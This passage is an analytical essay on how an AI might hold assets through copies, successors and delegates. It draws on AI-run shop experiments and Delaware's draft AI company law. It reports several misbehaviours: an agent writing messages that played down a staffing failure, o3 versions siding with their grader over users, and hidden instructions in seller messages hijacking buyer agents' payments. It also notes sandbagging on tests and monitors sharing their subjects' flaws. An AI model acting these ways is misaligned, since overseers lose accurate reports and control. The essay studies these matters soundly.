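Loyal copies pose a problem for the reply that an agent can own more than it can operate. If an AI's delegates share its aims and knowledge, it can operate everything it owns, so passive ownership looks unnecessary. If they lack either, passive ownership looks unreliable, because the AI loses some of the return, as the owners of hotels and oil fields did.

A delegate can be loyal without being able to share everything it knows. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* notes that private information alone does no harm when everyone's aims match, since the agents report truthfully. It also explains why AI agents will have private information. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so a supervisor never sees most of what its agents have read.

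Suppose a supervisor has room for a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and oversees a thousand copies that have each read a million. It can give each copy's report a thousand tokens, or 0.1% of what the copy read. Even an honest copy has to guess which 0.1% matters, and it may not realise when it guesses wrong, just as the people who redrew Bartlett's owl turned it into a cat without realising it.

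An AI in this position would often do best to let its copies make their own decisions. Suppose a factory earns 100 a year when a local copy makes the decisions. A central AI with all the information could earn 110 by coordinating the factory's plans with those of other factories, but collecting the information would cost 15, leaving 95. The AI therefore leaves the local copy in charge and earns 10 less than the ideal. That 10 is never earned, so no manager can save it up to buy votes or start a rival business.

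A company staffed by copies of one AI is much like Berkshire Hathaway, except that Berkshire had to find managers it could trust and worry about who would replace them. The difficulty of coordination still limits how well the company's factories work together, but it doesn't limit how many are worth owning.

So the middle ground remains, and more holdings would still be useful to the AI, but this is because its delegates are loyal, not because it owns the holdings passively. It also becomes hard to say whether the AI is managing what it owns, since the copies together manage everything and the original manages almost nothing.

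An AI with perfectly loyal, well-informed copies might still want some passive stakes, because running a copy uses computing power. Suppose putting a copy in charge of a company costs 4 a year more than keeping its present managers, who waste or pocket 10% of the return. The copy would save 10 a year at a company that returns 100, but only 2 at one that returns 20. The break-even point is a return of 40, so the AI would run its large holdings itself and leave the small ones to other people. It might also hold passive stakes in companies whose staff know something it can't learn, or that the law requires people to run.

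### Copies that compete or drift apart

Copies may be less loyal than this assumes. The law professor Peter Salib gives one reason in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). If an AI wants to maximise the amount of metal that it bends itself, a copy with the same goal wants to maximise the amount that the copy bends. The two then compete for metal, like two runners who both want to win a race.

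Salib expects goals like this to be common because developers train an AI by rewarding it for what it does itself. Rewarding it whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would teach it very little. This argument is plausible for a system trained to raise its own score, but less convincing for one trained to carry out whatever task it receives, since two copies asked to repair the same bridge could both just want the bridge repaired.

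The original could also shut each copy down after one task and forbid it from copying itself. That would leave little time for rivalry to develop, but it would suit short jobs, such as a delivery, better than long ones, such as running a mine for ten years.

*How to Count AIs* traces an AI's goals partly to its instructions and the memories it builds up, so copies that run for years in different jobs may come to want different things. A copy that has spent years defending a mine's budget might start to behave like any other head of a mine.

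Even copies that agree can get in each other's way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how agents that share a goal and perform well alone can still choose incompatible strategies. For example, two delivery robots that meet in a corridor could each wait for the other to pass. Salib adds that the behavior of large groups, such as companies and governments, often departs from their members' goals.

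Competition may have the opposite effect. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* considers software that imitates individual human brains closely enough to do the same work. People could copy these emulations cheaply, and the copies would then diverge. Shulman argues that evolutionary pressure would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

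*How to Count AIs* applies a similar argument to companies run by AI. Their AI managers would have good reason to share control only with systems whose goals they were sure of, and to keep auditing those systems. A company that chose badly would lose its assets and close. This gives us reason to expect the surviving companies to be well organised, but an AI couldn't infer from it whether its own first thousand copies will stay loyal.

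The original AI could monitor its copies. The opening post of *Doom doubts*, an online discussion, argues that a system with many agents would be far more powerful than any one of them, and so could monitor and correct them. This works if the agents go wrong one at a time, but copies of one AI share its flaws and might all go wrong together.

Suppose a thousand unrelated managers each have a 1% chance per year of ruining the company they run. Their owner loses about ten companies in the first year, which is bad but predictable. If a thousand copies of one AI run the companies instead, they might share a flaw that has a 1% chance each year of ruining all the companies at once. The expected loss in the first year is the same, and in most years nothing happens, but the owner has about a 40% chance of losing everything within fifty years.

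Someone who found a message that fooled one copy could send it to all the others, and a supervisor that was also a copy might fall for it too. The AI could use different AI systems to check the copies, but they might have different aims, which is the problem that copying was supposed to solve.

### Successors are harder to trust than copies

An AI might want delegates more capable than itself. Copying itself can't produce them, so it would have to train a successor. Salib argues that the AI would then have the same problem people have with AI, because a more capable successor with different goals could take its resources or destroy it.

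Training a successor with the same rewards doesn't guarantee the same goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were always scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all before opening the last chest. It had learned to value collecting keys, which had gone along with the reward in training.

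Salib imagines the same thing happening to an AI that learned to love bending metal into paperclips. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting them is faster and comes to prefer casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the original cares about bending, so it sees the project as a failure. The original could copy the reward formula exactly, but to copy its own learned goals it would first have to find them among billions of numbers, which people can't yet do reliably either.

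Whether an AI improves itself then depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: building a better system, recognising the danger, and aligning the better system with its own goals. Salib expects recognising the danger to be easiest and alignment to be hardest, so an AI would probably see the risk early and hold off on improving itself. In three of the six possible orders, alignment comes soon enough that the AI never pauses, and Salib rates these as the most dangerous for people.

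The economist Joshua Gans reached a related conclusion with a formal model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In the model's economy, the strong can take anything from the weak. An AI that makes paperclips can gain power fast enough only by switching on another AI that specialises in gathering power. That specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip maker and would take its resources too, so the paperclip maker never switches it on. Instead, the paperclip maker gets its resources through trade and uses research specialists, which can't seize anything.

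The AI in Gans's argument is like an East India Company whose directors foresaw what their army would do in Bengal and so never raised one. But this result depends on the AI needing a separate system to gather power. Gans accepts that the danger returns if the AI can add that ability to itself and keep its original goals.

A company staffed by copies of one AI may also lose its owner's intent over a long line of successors, as a long chain of command can. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that an agent that modifies itself and optimises imperfectly can drift exponentially from its original goals, whereas one that merely lacks knowledge doesn't drift. If each version kept 99% of the previous version's aims, for example, the hundredth would keep roughly 37% of the original's.

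Today's AI systems don't seem reluctant to build others. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes asking a publicly available AI to train as large a language model as it could. The AI did so without further help and, when asked to improve the new model, tried many kinds of changes, apparently with some success. This is only weak evidence against Salib, because the new model was far less capable than the AI that made it and couldn't have threatened that AI. But it suggests that AI systems may build successors because people ask them to, whether or not this serves any goals of their own.

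For an AI that only wants to run more factories, copies look like the safer choice. They start with its learned goals, whatever those are, so it doesn't have to solve alignment before making them. Faster hardware is fairly safe too, although Salib warns that a mind running much faster might develop different goals.

### How much trust a job needs

However, an AI doesn't have to trust a delegate with everything. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that it matters a great deal whether a principal delegates every possible decision or only some.

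The argument begins with an earlier result about a principal and a delegate who want the same things but may have different beliefs. The principal should be willing to hand over every decision only if it trusts the delegate's estimates completely. For example, if it learned that the delegate expected an investment to return at least 10, it would have to expect at least 10 as well.

Herrmann and colleagues then consider a principal and a delegate whose values differ. Under some technical assumptions, the principal should hand over every decision only if, after learning what the delegate believes and wants, it would prefer one option to another only when the delegate does too. That requires nearly perfect alignment, because some decisions depend on even small differences in values. If an owner values steel slightly more than copper and the delegate values copper slightly more, they will agree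 about almost everything, but they will disagree when choosing between a mountain of steel and a mountain of copper.

Delegating only some decisions requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, a principal can choose whether to open boxes with uncertain contents. It has access to three, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. It leaves the third closed, so if each box is equally likely to come up, it earns 0.67 on average. A delegate with the same beliefs and judgment can also reach two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5 on average, and so earns 1.9 on average. The principal should delegate even if the delegate keeps 1 each time, since that still leaves the principal 0.9 on average.

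The theorem assumes that both sides have consistent beliefs and always choose what they expect to be best, which real AI systems may not do. Still, it shows why an AI could use somewhat unreliable copies. A copy that is only allowed to buy ore below a fixed price doesn't need to be as perfectly aligned as one that runs everything. *How to Count AIs* describes how digital credentials could enforce such limits, for example by letting one copy view a network's settings but not change them, and letting another spend up to $100.

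But narrow jobs leave some cases uncovered, such as the phone mast that the warehouse lease didn't mention. If the original AI decides all of these cases, its attention again limits how much it can control. If it appoints a copy to decide them, that copy needs something close to the broad trust that is hard to justify according to the theorem.

Economists' models of delegation answer only part of the question. They help explain how much a delegate can take beyond what it needs to accept the job, which economists call an agency rent. Rents tend to rise when a task is complex and hard to monitor, and to fall when delegates compete for the work. Copying an AI is cheap, which should increase competition, but copies with the same goals may have no reason to compete with each other.

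The economist Robin Hanson has used this research to question scenarios in which AI delegates cause a catastrophe, since human delegates rarely take anywhere near that much. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that the rents could be ordinary. He worries that AI systems would become rich by collecting many of them and later use that wealth against people's interests. The models cover how much a delegate takes, but not what it does with the money years later.

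Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action available to the delegate, so they can't show how likely the delegate is to do something harmful that the principal didn't foresee. Few include a delegate cleverer than its principal. That is a serious gap when people delegate to advanced AI, or when an AI delegates to its successor. It matters less for an AI and its copy, because the two start out equally capable and the original can largely anticipate what the copy might think of.

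Economists also usually assume that somebody will enforce the contract. Loyal copies don't remove that need, because they protect an owner only from its own managers. Wingtech's founder was running its subsidiary Nexperia himself, which is about as close as a human owner can get to putting a copy in charge. A Dutch court still suspended him and took away Wingtech's votes.

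## AI agents put in charge of other agents: what experiments found

A vending machine business at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, may be the closest thing yet to a company staffed by copies of one AI. In late 2025, its shopkeeper and chief executive ran on the same model. They still had trouble running the shop, even though neither had a salary or career to protect.

### A chief executive for a vending machine

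Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes two phases of a business that the company ran with Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents handle real companies. In the first phase, which Anthropic made public in June 2025, a single agent called Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to run a small shop in the San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

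In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and its boss was another agent, Seymour Cash. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and told Claudius to get approval for all financial decisions. Claudius reported back in a chat channel.

The business did much better, expanding to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. But Cash may not have been the reason. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved, but store credits doubled and refunds, which give up the whole price rather than part of it, tripled.

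Cash, the chief executive, approved about 89% of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and refused the rest, more than a hundred in all. Some of the approvals were presumably right, since a customer whose order never arrives should get a refund, but Anthropic doesn't count how many were mistakes. It concludes that the business may have made money despite Cash.

One reason is that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Suppose a shopkeeper fails to notice one bad deal in five. An equally skilled supervisor with different blind spots would miss about a fifth of those, so one bad deal in 25 would go through. A supervisor with the same blind spots would catch none of them, however loyal it was. When an employee proposed agreeing in advance on a price for a large January delivery of onions, both Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958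 American law bans onion futures.

Procedures and records helped more. Anthropic made Claudius research prices and delivery times before promising anything, and gave it stock records showing what it had paid for each item. A third agent, Clothius, took over T-shirts and other custom products, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks this worked partly because the two agents had clearly separate jobs. Warren Buffett was willing to accept a few bad decisions to avoid bureaucracy, but he could choose managers who had shown good judgment for decades.

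People could also take over the business by talking to the agents running it. While Claudius was holding a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive. To Vima reported that Wall Street Journal reporters testing the system got Claudius to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and staged a boardroom coup against Cash.

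Allen Wu needed a seal and a business licence to keep control of Arm China. Mihir's colleagues displaced Cash just by telling a story, but Anthropic could put Cash back in charge without going to court because it controlled the software.

### A shop with human staff

Andon Labs then gave an agent people to manage. An agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026 and sells gifts, books and candles. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. In August, Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

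The shop hadn't made a profit by mid-September. It had lost $13,000 by late April, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). By September the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reported that the shop was already "down $62k" after four months. The last two figures would be consistent if $62,000 was the amount left rather than the amount lost.

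The rent is $7,500 a month. If Luna pays it from that account, five months of rent would explain $37,500 of a $40,000 loss. Wages and computing must have cost much more than the remaining $2,500, and SFGate reported that sales were far below the cost of Luna's computing alone. So Andon Labs probably pays some of the bills separately, and the true loss is probably larger. A human manager might have lost money there too, but nobody has run a similar shop nearby for comparison.

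Luna has trouble remembering what it has decided. It wrote an attendance policy, forgot it, and for months gave warnings and extra training to a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation. One of the lab's founders said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

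Luna also makes itself a bottleneck. SFGate's reporter had to buy a soda from Luna by phone, even though a clerk was standing there. The clerk, Felix, said he almost runs the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar problems. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. In its first month or so the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. An Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's limited context window. Once an old order drops out of the window, Mona can no longer take it into account.

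The café still wasn't making a profit in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in. By comparison, Host Hotels pays its managers about 4% of revenue. Mona's computing would take a smaller share of revenue at a busier café, because much of Mona's work is the same whether ten customers come or three hundred. If the computing costs $60 a day, that is all the revenue from ten $6 sales but only about 3% of the revenue from three hundred.

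### Mistakes and motives

When an agent gets something wrong, its owner needs to know whether it made a mistake or was pursuing a different aim, because better information fixes the first but may not fix the second. One rough test is to give the agent the fact it was missing and see what it does. Cash cancelled the onion contract when it learned about the law, so the contract looks like a mistake. Luna recommended the dismissal after finding its own policy, so forgetting the policy probably explains much of the delay.

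The agents' generosity is harder to explain as a mistake. Cash insisted on profit margins of at least 50% but kept approving refunds. Luna gave staff days off even when that meant closing the shop, presumably knowing it would lose sales. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". A few months earlier, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had found that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none had made a meaningful profit despite regular help. This is a mild conflict of aims, in which the agent keeps nothing for itself but the owner still makes less money.

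In April, Luna failed to schedule any staff for three days. Axel Backlund, the lab's other founder, said in ABC7 News' *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* that Luna then wrote messages playing the problem down. Luna may have been protecting its reputation, as a human manager would, or only imitating how people write after a mistake. Either way, its owner got a misleading report.

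The experiments also covered only a few small businesses, run on models that newer ones have surpassed, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it will.

### When a team beats one agent

To learn whether organisation itself helps, researchers have to run the same tasks many times and change only how the agents work together. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared one agent working alone with four kinds of team:

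- **Independent:** agents work separately, and the system combines their results.
- **Centralised:** a coordinator hands out the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised:** agents talk to each other without a coordinator.
- **Hybrid:** agents have a coordinator but can also talk directly.

The tasks were web research, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, fixing software and using a computer's command line. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, which makes the comparison fairer than most. Agents that talked to each other used part of that budget to do so, which left less for the task, and each saw only part of the work.

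The results depended heavily on the task. Teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a lone agent on financial analysis, which is like going from 30% right to 54%. Financial analysis can be split up, with one agent studying a company's costs while another studies its sales. Every kind of team did worse than a lone agent on planning, by 39% to 70%, because each step depends on the ones before it. Once a lone agent got more than 45% of a task right, adding other agents tended to make the results worse.

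Errors in the agents' work grew 17.2-fold in independent teams but only 4.4-fold under a coordinator. A coordinator that checks each piece of work before using it prevents about three-quarters of the growth in errors. These figures describe how mistakes spread through the steps of the work. They can't mean that final answers were wrong 17 times as often, because that is impossible wherever a lone agent already fails more than 6% of the time.

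In Williamson's model, every extra level of a hierarchy loses some of the owner's intent. These results suggest that a level can also catch errors made below it, so a longer chain isn't always worse. Anthropic's experience with Seymour Cash seems to conflict with this, but the two cases probably involved different kinds of error. A checker can catch a slip, such as a wrong figure, even if it is a copy of the agent it checks, but it won't catch a habit they share, such as being too generous.

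Kim and colleagues also built a formula to predict how well a team will do. It explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, but it picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases they held back for testing. The ranking of arrangements also held up on newer models they hadn't used to build it. The 45% threshold is less likely to last. Better models exceed it on more of the old tasks, but they also make harder tasks worth trying, and teams may help with those.

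Andon Labs' businesses now use a version of the centralised arrangement. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent with other agents under it that handle buying, customer messages and logistics.

### How many agents are too many

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) examines larger teams of agents building applications. Its title refers to a 1975 book by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The study found that each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight agents, then more as it grew further.

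Suppose, for example, that a job takes 640,000 tokens of work, which the agents divide equally, and that each agent uses another 10,000 tokens keeping up with each of the others.

| Agents | Tokens per agent | Tokens for the whole team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| 4 | 190,000 | 760,000 |
| 8 | 150,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 16 | 190,000 | 3,040,000 |

With more agents, each does less of the work but has more colleagues to follow. In the example, the two effects balance at eight.

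But the owner pays for the whole team, and the cost rises with each added agent, as it did in the study. In the example, eight agents cost nearly twice as much as one, so they are worth having only if they finish sooner or do better work. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* recommends comparing designs that differ by a single agent. Here a ninth agent would add 160,000 tokens, so the owner should ask how much faster or better the work would be with it.

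The limit also depends on which agents have to communicate with each other. If sixteen agents each sent one 10,000-token report to a coordinator and nothing to each other, writing and reading the reports would take 320,000 tokens, and the whole job would take 960,000 instead of about 3 million. The coordinator would then become the limit, because a hundred agents would send it a million tokens to read. So eight agents is probably not a general limit for AI teams, but these agents do seem to have a coordination limit.

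### Agents that buy from agents

The second way an owner can use more than it can manage is by paying other people's agents for results. Microsoft researchers tested this in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented businesses such as restaurants and building contractors.

The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them exactly the right businesses to choose from. With ordinary search and more options, they did much worse. They also tended to accept the first offer, so answering quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality.

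Always taking the first offer could be expensive for an owner. If offers are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, the first is worth 50 on average and the best of three is worth 75, so a buyer who always takes the first gets a third less than it could have. Sellers also learn to spend money on getting their offers in faster.

The researchers also let some sellers cheat, for example by using fake credentials or hiding instructions to the buying agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tricks, but hidden instructions got GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b, a small open model, to send all their payments to the cheating sellers. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gap between them suggests that better models can largely fix this weakness. As with the vending machine, the buying agents that failed were deceived rather than disloyal.

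### Whose side a delegate takes

Some delegates may serve someone other than their owner. Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. A grader, often a program or another AI, scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether this teaches a model to try to satisfy the grader.

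Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, then taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

That is a conflict of aims, because the model knew what both sides wanted and chose between them. The researchers had to create the disagreement artificially, and safety training might have changed the result, so the study doesn't show how often a finished model would do this. The result is still worrying for anyone who delegates to such a model. If an AI supervisor asks for reliable software, a subordinate that aims to satisfy whatever scores it may write software that passes the tests but isn't reliable. Similarly, the East India Company's directors judged their servants mainly by the goods that reached London, and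 the servants delivered those goods.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that economists already have tools for the problems a supervising agent faces. The supervisor may not know what a subordinate is like before giving it a job, or what the subordinate does afterwards. The first problem calls for better screening, and the second for closer monitoring or payment by results.

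The paper illustrates the second with a gold mine. A miner who works hard has a two-in-three chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold, and otherwise finds $500 worth. A miner who idles has only a one-in-three chance of the bigger find. The owner can't see whether the miner is working, so if pay doesn't depend on results, the miner idles and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the bigger find is enough to make hard work worthwhile for the miner, and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

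It is less clear what would count as a bonus for an AI. Claudius had no use for $100. Højmark and colleagues' result suggests that a high score might work for some models, but also that those models would then look for ways to please whoever scores them. Screening has a similar weakness, because a model that cares about its grader will behave well when it thinks it is being graded.

### Rules for delegating

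Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) take a milder view in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, published by Google DeepMind. They write that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that advanced models have deliberately underperformed on tests in controlled experiments. Their proposals would help with mistakes as well as disloyalty.

An owner can match how much it trusts an agent to the task. It can accept a mathematical proof from an agent it doesn't trust, because a computer can check the proof. Open-ended research needs either a trusted agent or checking that takes a lot of work. Sending an email should require more authority than drafting one, because a sent email is harder to undo.

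Another approach is to work out a span of control, the number of subordinates one supervisor can handle. This depends on how much the supervisor has to check. Suppose each agent makes 100 decisions a day and a supervisor can properly review 500. If it has to review every decision, it can handle five agents. If it only has to review the one in fifty that is important or irreversible, it can handle 250, provided someone can identify those decisions in advance. The same calculation applies to human supervisors, and Tomašev and colleagues want to know how many agents a human expert can oversee before getting tired and missing things.

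Tomašev and colleagues also worry about agents that obey too readily. A capable agent may give a subordinate a vague or unsuitable order, and the subordinate, trained to follow instructions, may not object. In a chain of such agents, a small misunderstanding at the top passes to the bottom. The researchers want agents to recognise when a permitted request is doubtful enough to question or refer to a human.

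At Andon Market, Felix sometimes ignores Luna's orders to check something in the back, because nobody would be watching the sales floor. Luna has also asked him more than once to remove a "loose coaster" from the floor that is actually a built-in electrical cover. Ignoring orders is probably easier for Felix because Andon Labs, his legal employer, guarantees his pay whatever Luna thinks of him.

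## Delaware's proposed AI company: who may hold title

Luna manages Andon Market but owns none of it, because only a legal person can own property, make contracts or sue. People and companies are legal persons, but AI systems aren't. Unless the law changed, somebody else would have to hold a passive stake for an AI.

Few lawmakers want to make that change directly. The European Parliament suggested "electronic personality" for AI in 2017, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that later official reports point to the dangers of treating AI as human. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes laws in Idaho and Utah that stop courts from recognising an AI as a legal person. Delaware is considering an indirect route, in which an AI would run a company, which is already a legal person, without becoming one itself.

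### A company with an AI manager

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create a new kind of company called an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026), so other states may copy what it does.

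At first, AICs could exist only in a supervised trial, known as a regulatory sandbox. An organisation would apply to test one idea for up to 24 months, and the law would expire three years after enactment unless the legislature extended it. A committee that includes the attorney general and the chief justice would decide on applications, with no appeal. It could excuse applicants from particular rules if the agency responsible for each rule agreed, but not from criminal or consumer protection law. Applicants would have to swear that they could terminate the AI agent.

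As the AIC's manager, the agent would run the business and keep a signed record of everything it did. The AIC would have a single owner, called the member. The bill allows a person or a Delaware business to be the member, but the trial admits only organisations. The trial also lets AICs deal only with organisations, so a shop like Andon Market, which sells to passers-by, apparently couldn't take part.

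Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the law limits the member's liability, that Delaware doesn't endorse the test, and when the test will end. The public would learn less because, as Quinn points out, Delaware's freedom of information law wouldn't cover many of the records that regulators receive under the bill.

### The AI manages and someone else owns

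In the reply to the coordination objection, an AI owns assets while others run them. Delaware's draft reverses these roles, so the AI runs the business and the member has the right to its profits. The member can also read any of the company's records, retrain the agent, or dissolve the company at any time. Only the member can start a lawsuit in the company's name, so the AI couldn't sue on its own if somebody cheated the company.

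The company itself, however, could hold and sell property at the agent's direction, according to Stan (2026) in *Delaware AIC*, and the draft defines property broadly enough to include shares. A company that only holds shares is a poor fit for the trial, because the trial has to test a new way of doing business with somebody. But if Delaware made AICs permanent, one could own small stakes in thousands of companies. Like an index fund manager, the AI would then decide how to vote the shares while someone else received the dividends.

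The draft forbids an AIC to be the member of another AIC, presumably to keep AI companies from owning each other. But it doesn't seem to stop an AIC from owning an ordinary limited liability company (LLC), and an LLC can be a member of an AIC. Two AICs could therefore own each other through a pair of LLCs, with no human owner. The committee would probably shut this down during the trial, but a permanent law would need a better rule.

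### Capital, insurance and who pays for harm

An AIC would have to be "adequately capitalized". Among other things, its assets would have to exceed its debts by a minimum amount, and it would need at least that amount in cash. Under the draft, Delaware's secretary of state would set the amount. Insurance would be optional.

If the AIC had enough capital when it caused harm, the member would generally not be liable. The exceptions are fraud, deliberate lawbreaking, and letting the company act outside its stated purpose.

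However, another clause may undo much of this protection. Suppose the minimum is $50,000, and an AIC with $200,000 in assets and $100,000 in debts causes $2 million of harm. The member isn't liable for the harm itself, but must keep adding money so that the company stays adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. Once the victim wins in court, the company owes $2.1 million and is $1.95 million short of the minimum. The victim, now a creditor, could argue that the member has to fill the gap. A court would have to decide which clause prevails, unless the legislature settles it first.

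The draft is clearer about intent, which matters in many lawsuits and is hard to prove for software. It presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and records, and that the agent intends whatever a sensible person would expect its actions to cause.

### Still a draft in December

The bill came out of Delaware's AI Commission, whose annual report (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025) describes a subcommittee working on the sandbox. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reported on 7 December that the draft had cleared a legislative subcommittee, probably this one. Clearing a subcommittee is an early step. As of 19 November, according to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature, where it needs a three-fifths vote in each house because it imposes a tax.

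On 26 October, James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, to request documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

The plan's supporters made their case before Comer's letter. Krista Griffith and Stephanie Hansen, the lawmakers who sponsored an earlier resolution ordering the sandbox, presented it as a way to develop AI responsibly and put Delaware ahead of other states (Delaware News). Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, made a fuller argument in a July op-ed in Fortune (2026). They argued that AI agents will do business anyway, and that a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Stan notes that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the trial and that Nay's firm is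 building the system, so neither is a neutral judge.

They have a point that a victim can't sue software and needs another target, but the victim can already sue whoever made or used it. Markovic notes that a California law in force since January 2026 bars those defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. An AIC would give victims an extra defendant but might shield the member behind it.

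### Other ways to hold assets for an AI

In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a new category of non-human corporation. An AI's independence in such a company would depend on whether somebody must still own the company. If so, that owner could remove the AI, as in Delaware. Otherwise, Argentina's company registrar and courts would have to remove it.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American law may already allow a company with no owner. A person sets up an LLC and signs an operating agreement that commits it to act on the output of a particular piece of software. The person, who is the only member, then withdraws. If the LLC survives, it still holds its property but has no owner. State laws often dissolve an LLC that has had no members for about 90 days, though Bayern argued that in some states the agreement can override this. Nobody can be sure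 until a court rules on such a company. Delaware's draft would prevent this for AICs, because an AIC without a member has to dissolve.

An AI could also ask a person to act as its nominee, holding assets in the person's own name and following the AI's instructions. But an AI can't sue a nominee who keeps the assets. Suppose a nominee holds $1 million of shares that pay 5% a year, and could also earn 5% elsewhere. A fee of $10,000 a year forever is worth $200,000 to the nominee, far less than the shares themselves. Only a fee of $50,000 a year, which is everything the shares earn, would be worth as much as keeping them. A nominee with a conscience or a reputation to protect would accept less, but the AI would be relying on those motives instead of on a court.

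A cryptocurrency wallet needs no nominee. Whoever knows its private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in it, and an AI agent can store a key. But a key gives control, not legal ownership. Anyone who steals the key can take everything, and so can whoever runs the computer where the AI stores it, unless special hardware hides it. Some issuers of digital dollars can freeze them. A wallet also can't hold ordinary shares or a factory, because those belong to whoever is listed in the company's books or the land registry.

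| Route | Who holds title | Who could cut the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware AIC | The company | The member, the secretary of state or a court |
| Argentina's non-human corporation | The company | The registrar or a court, and any owner the law requires |
| LLC without members | The company | The registrar or a court |
| Nominee | The nominee | The nominee, or a court ruling against the nominee |
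| Cryptocurrency wallet | Legally unclear | Whoever else can get the key, and some currency issuers |

A bank could also close the account in any of the first four cases. In all five, whoever runs the AI model could turn it off. Nobody had an equivalent power over Allen Wu when he held Arm China's seal.

### Companies that copy themselves

In November 2026 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, attacked the whole idea of AI-run companies. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they argue that almost any rights for AI are a slippery slope to human disempowerment. Companies have acquired many of the rights people have, and an AI that runs a company can use those rights. Hoel's example, in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), is spending money to influence elections.

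Markovic worries most about a scenario in which thousands of AI-run companies register in the Marshall Islands, which already allows organisations run by software, and do business in America and Europe. When a regulator takes action against one, the group files court challenges, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and sets up new companies to hold them.

Copying a company is cheap. Forming one can take as little as an hour and seventy dollars, according to earlier legal research quoted in *Human Indignity* (2018). The same passage explains that copies are hard to eliminate because a court order against a copy in one country has no effect on copies in others.

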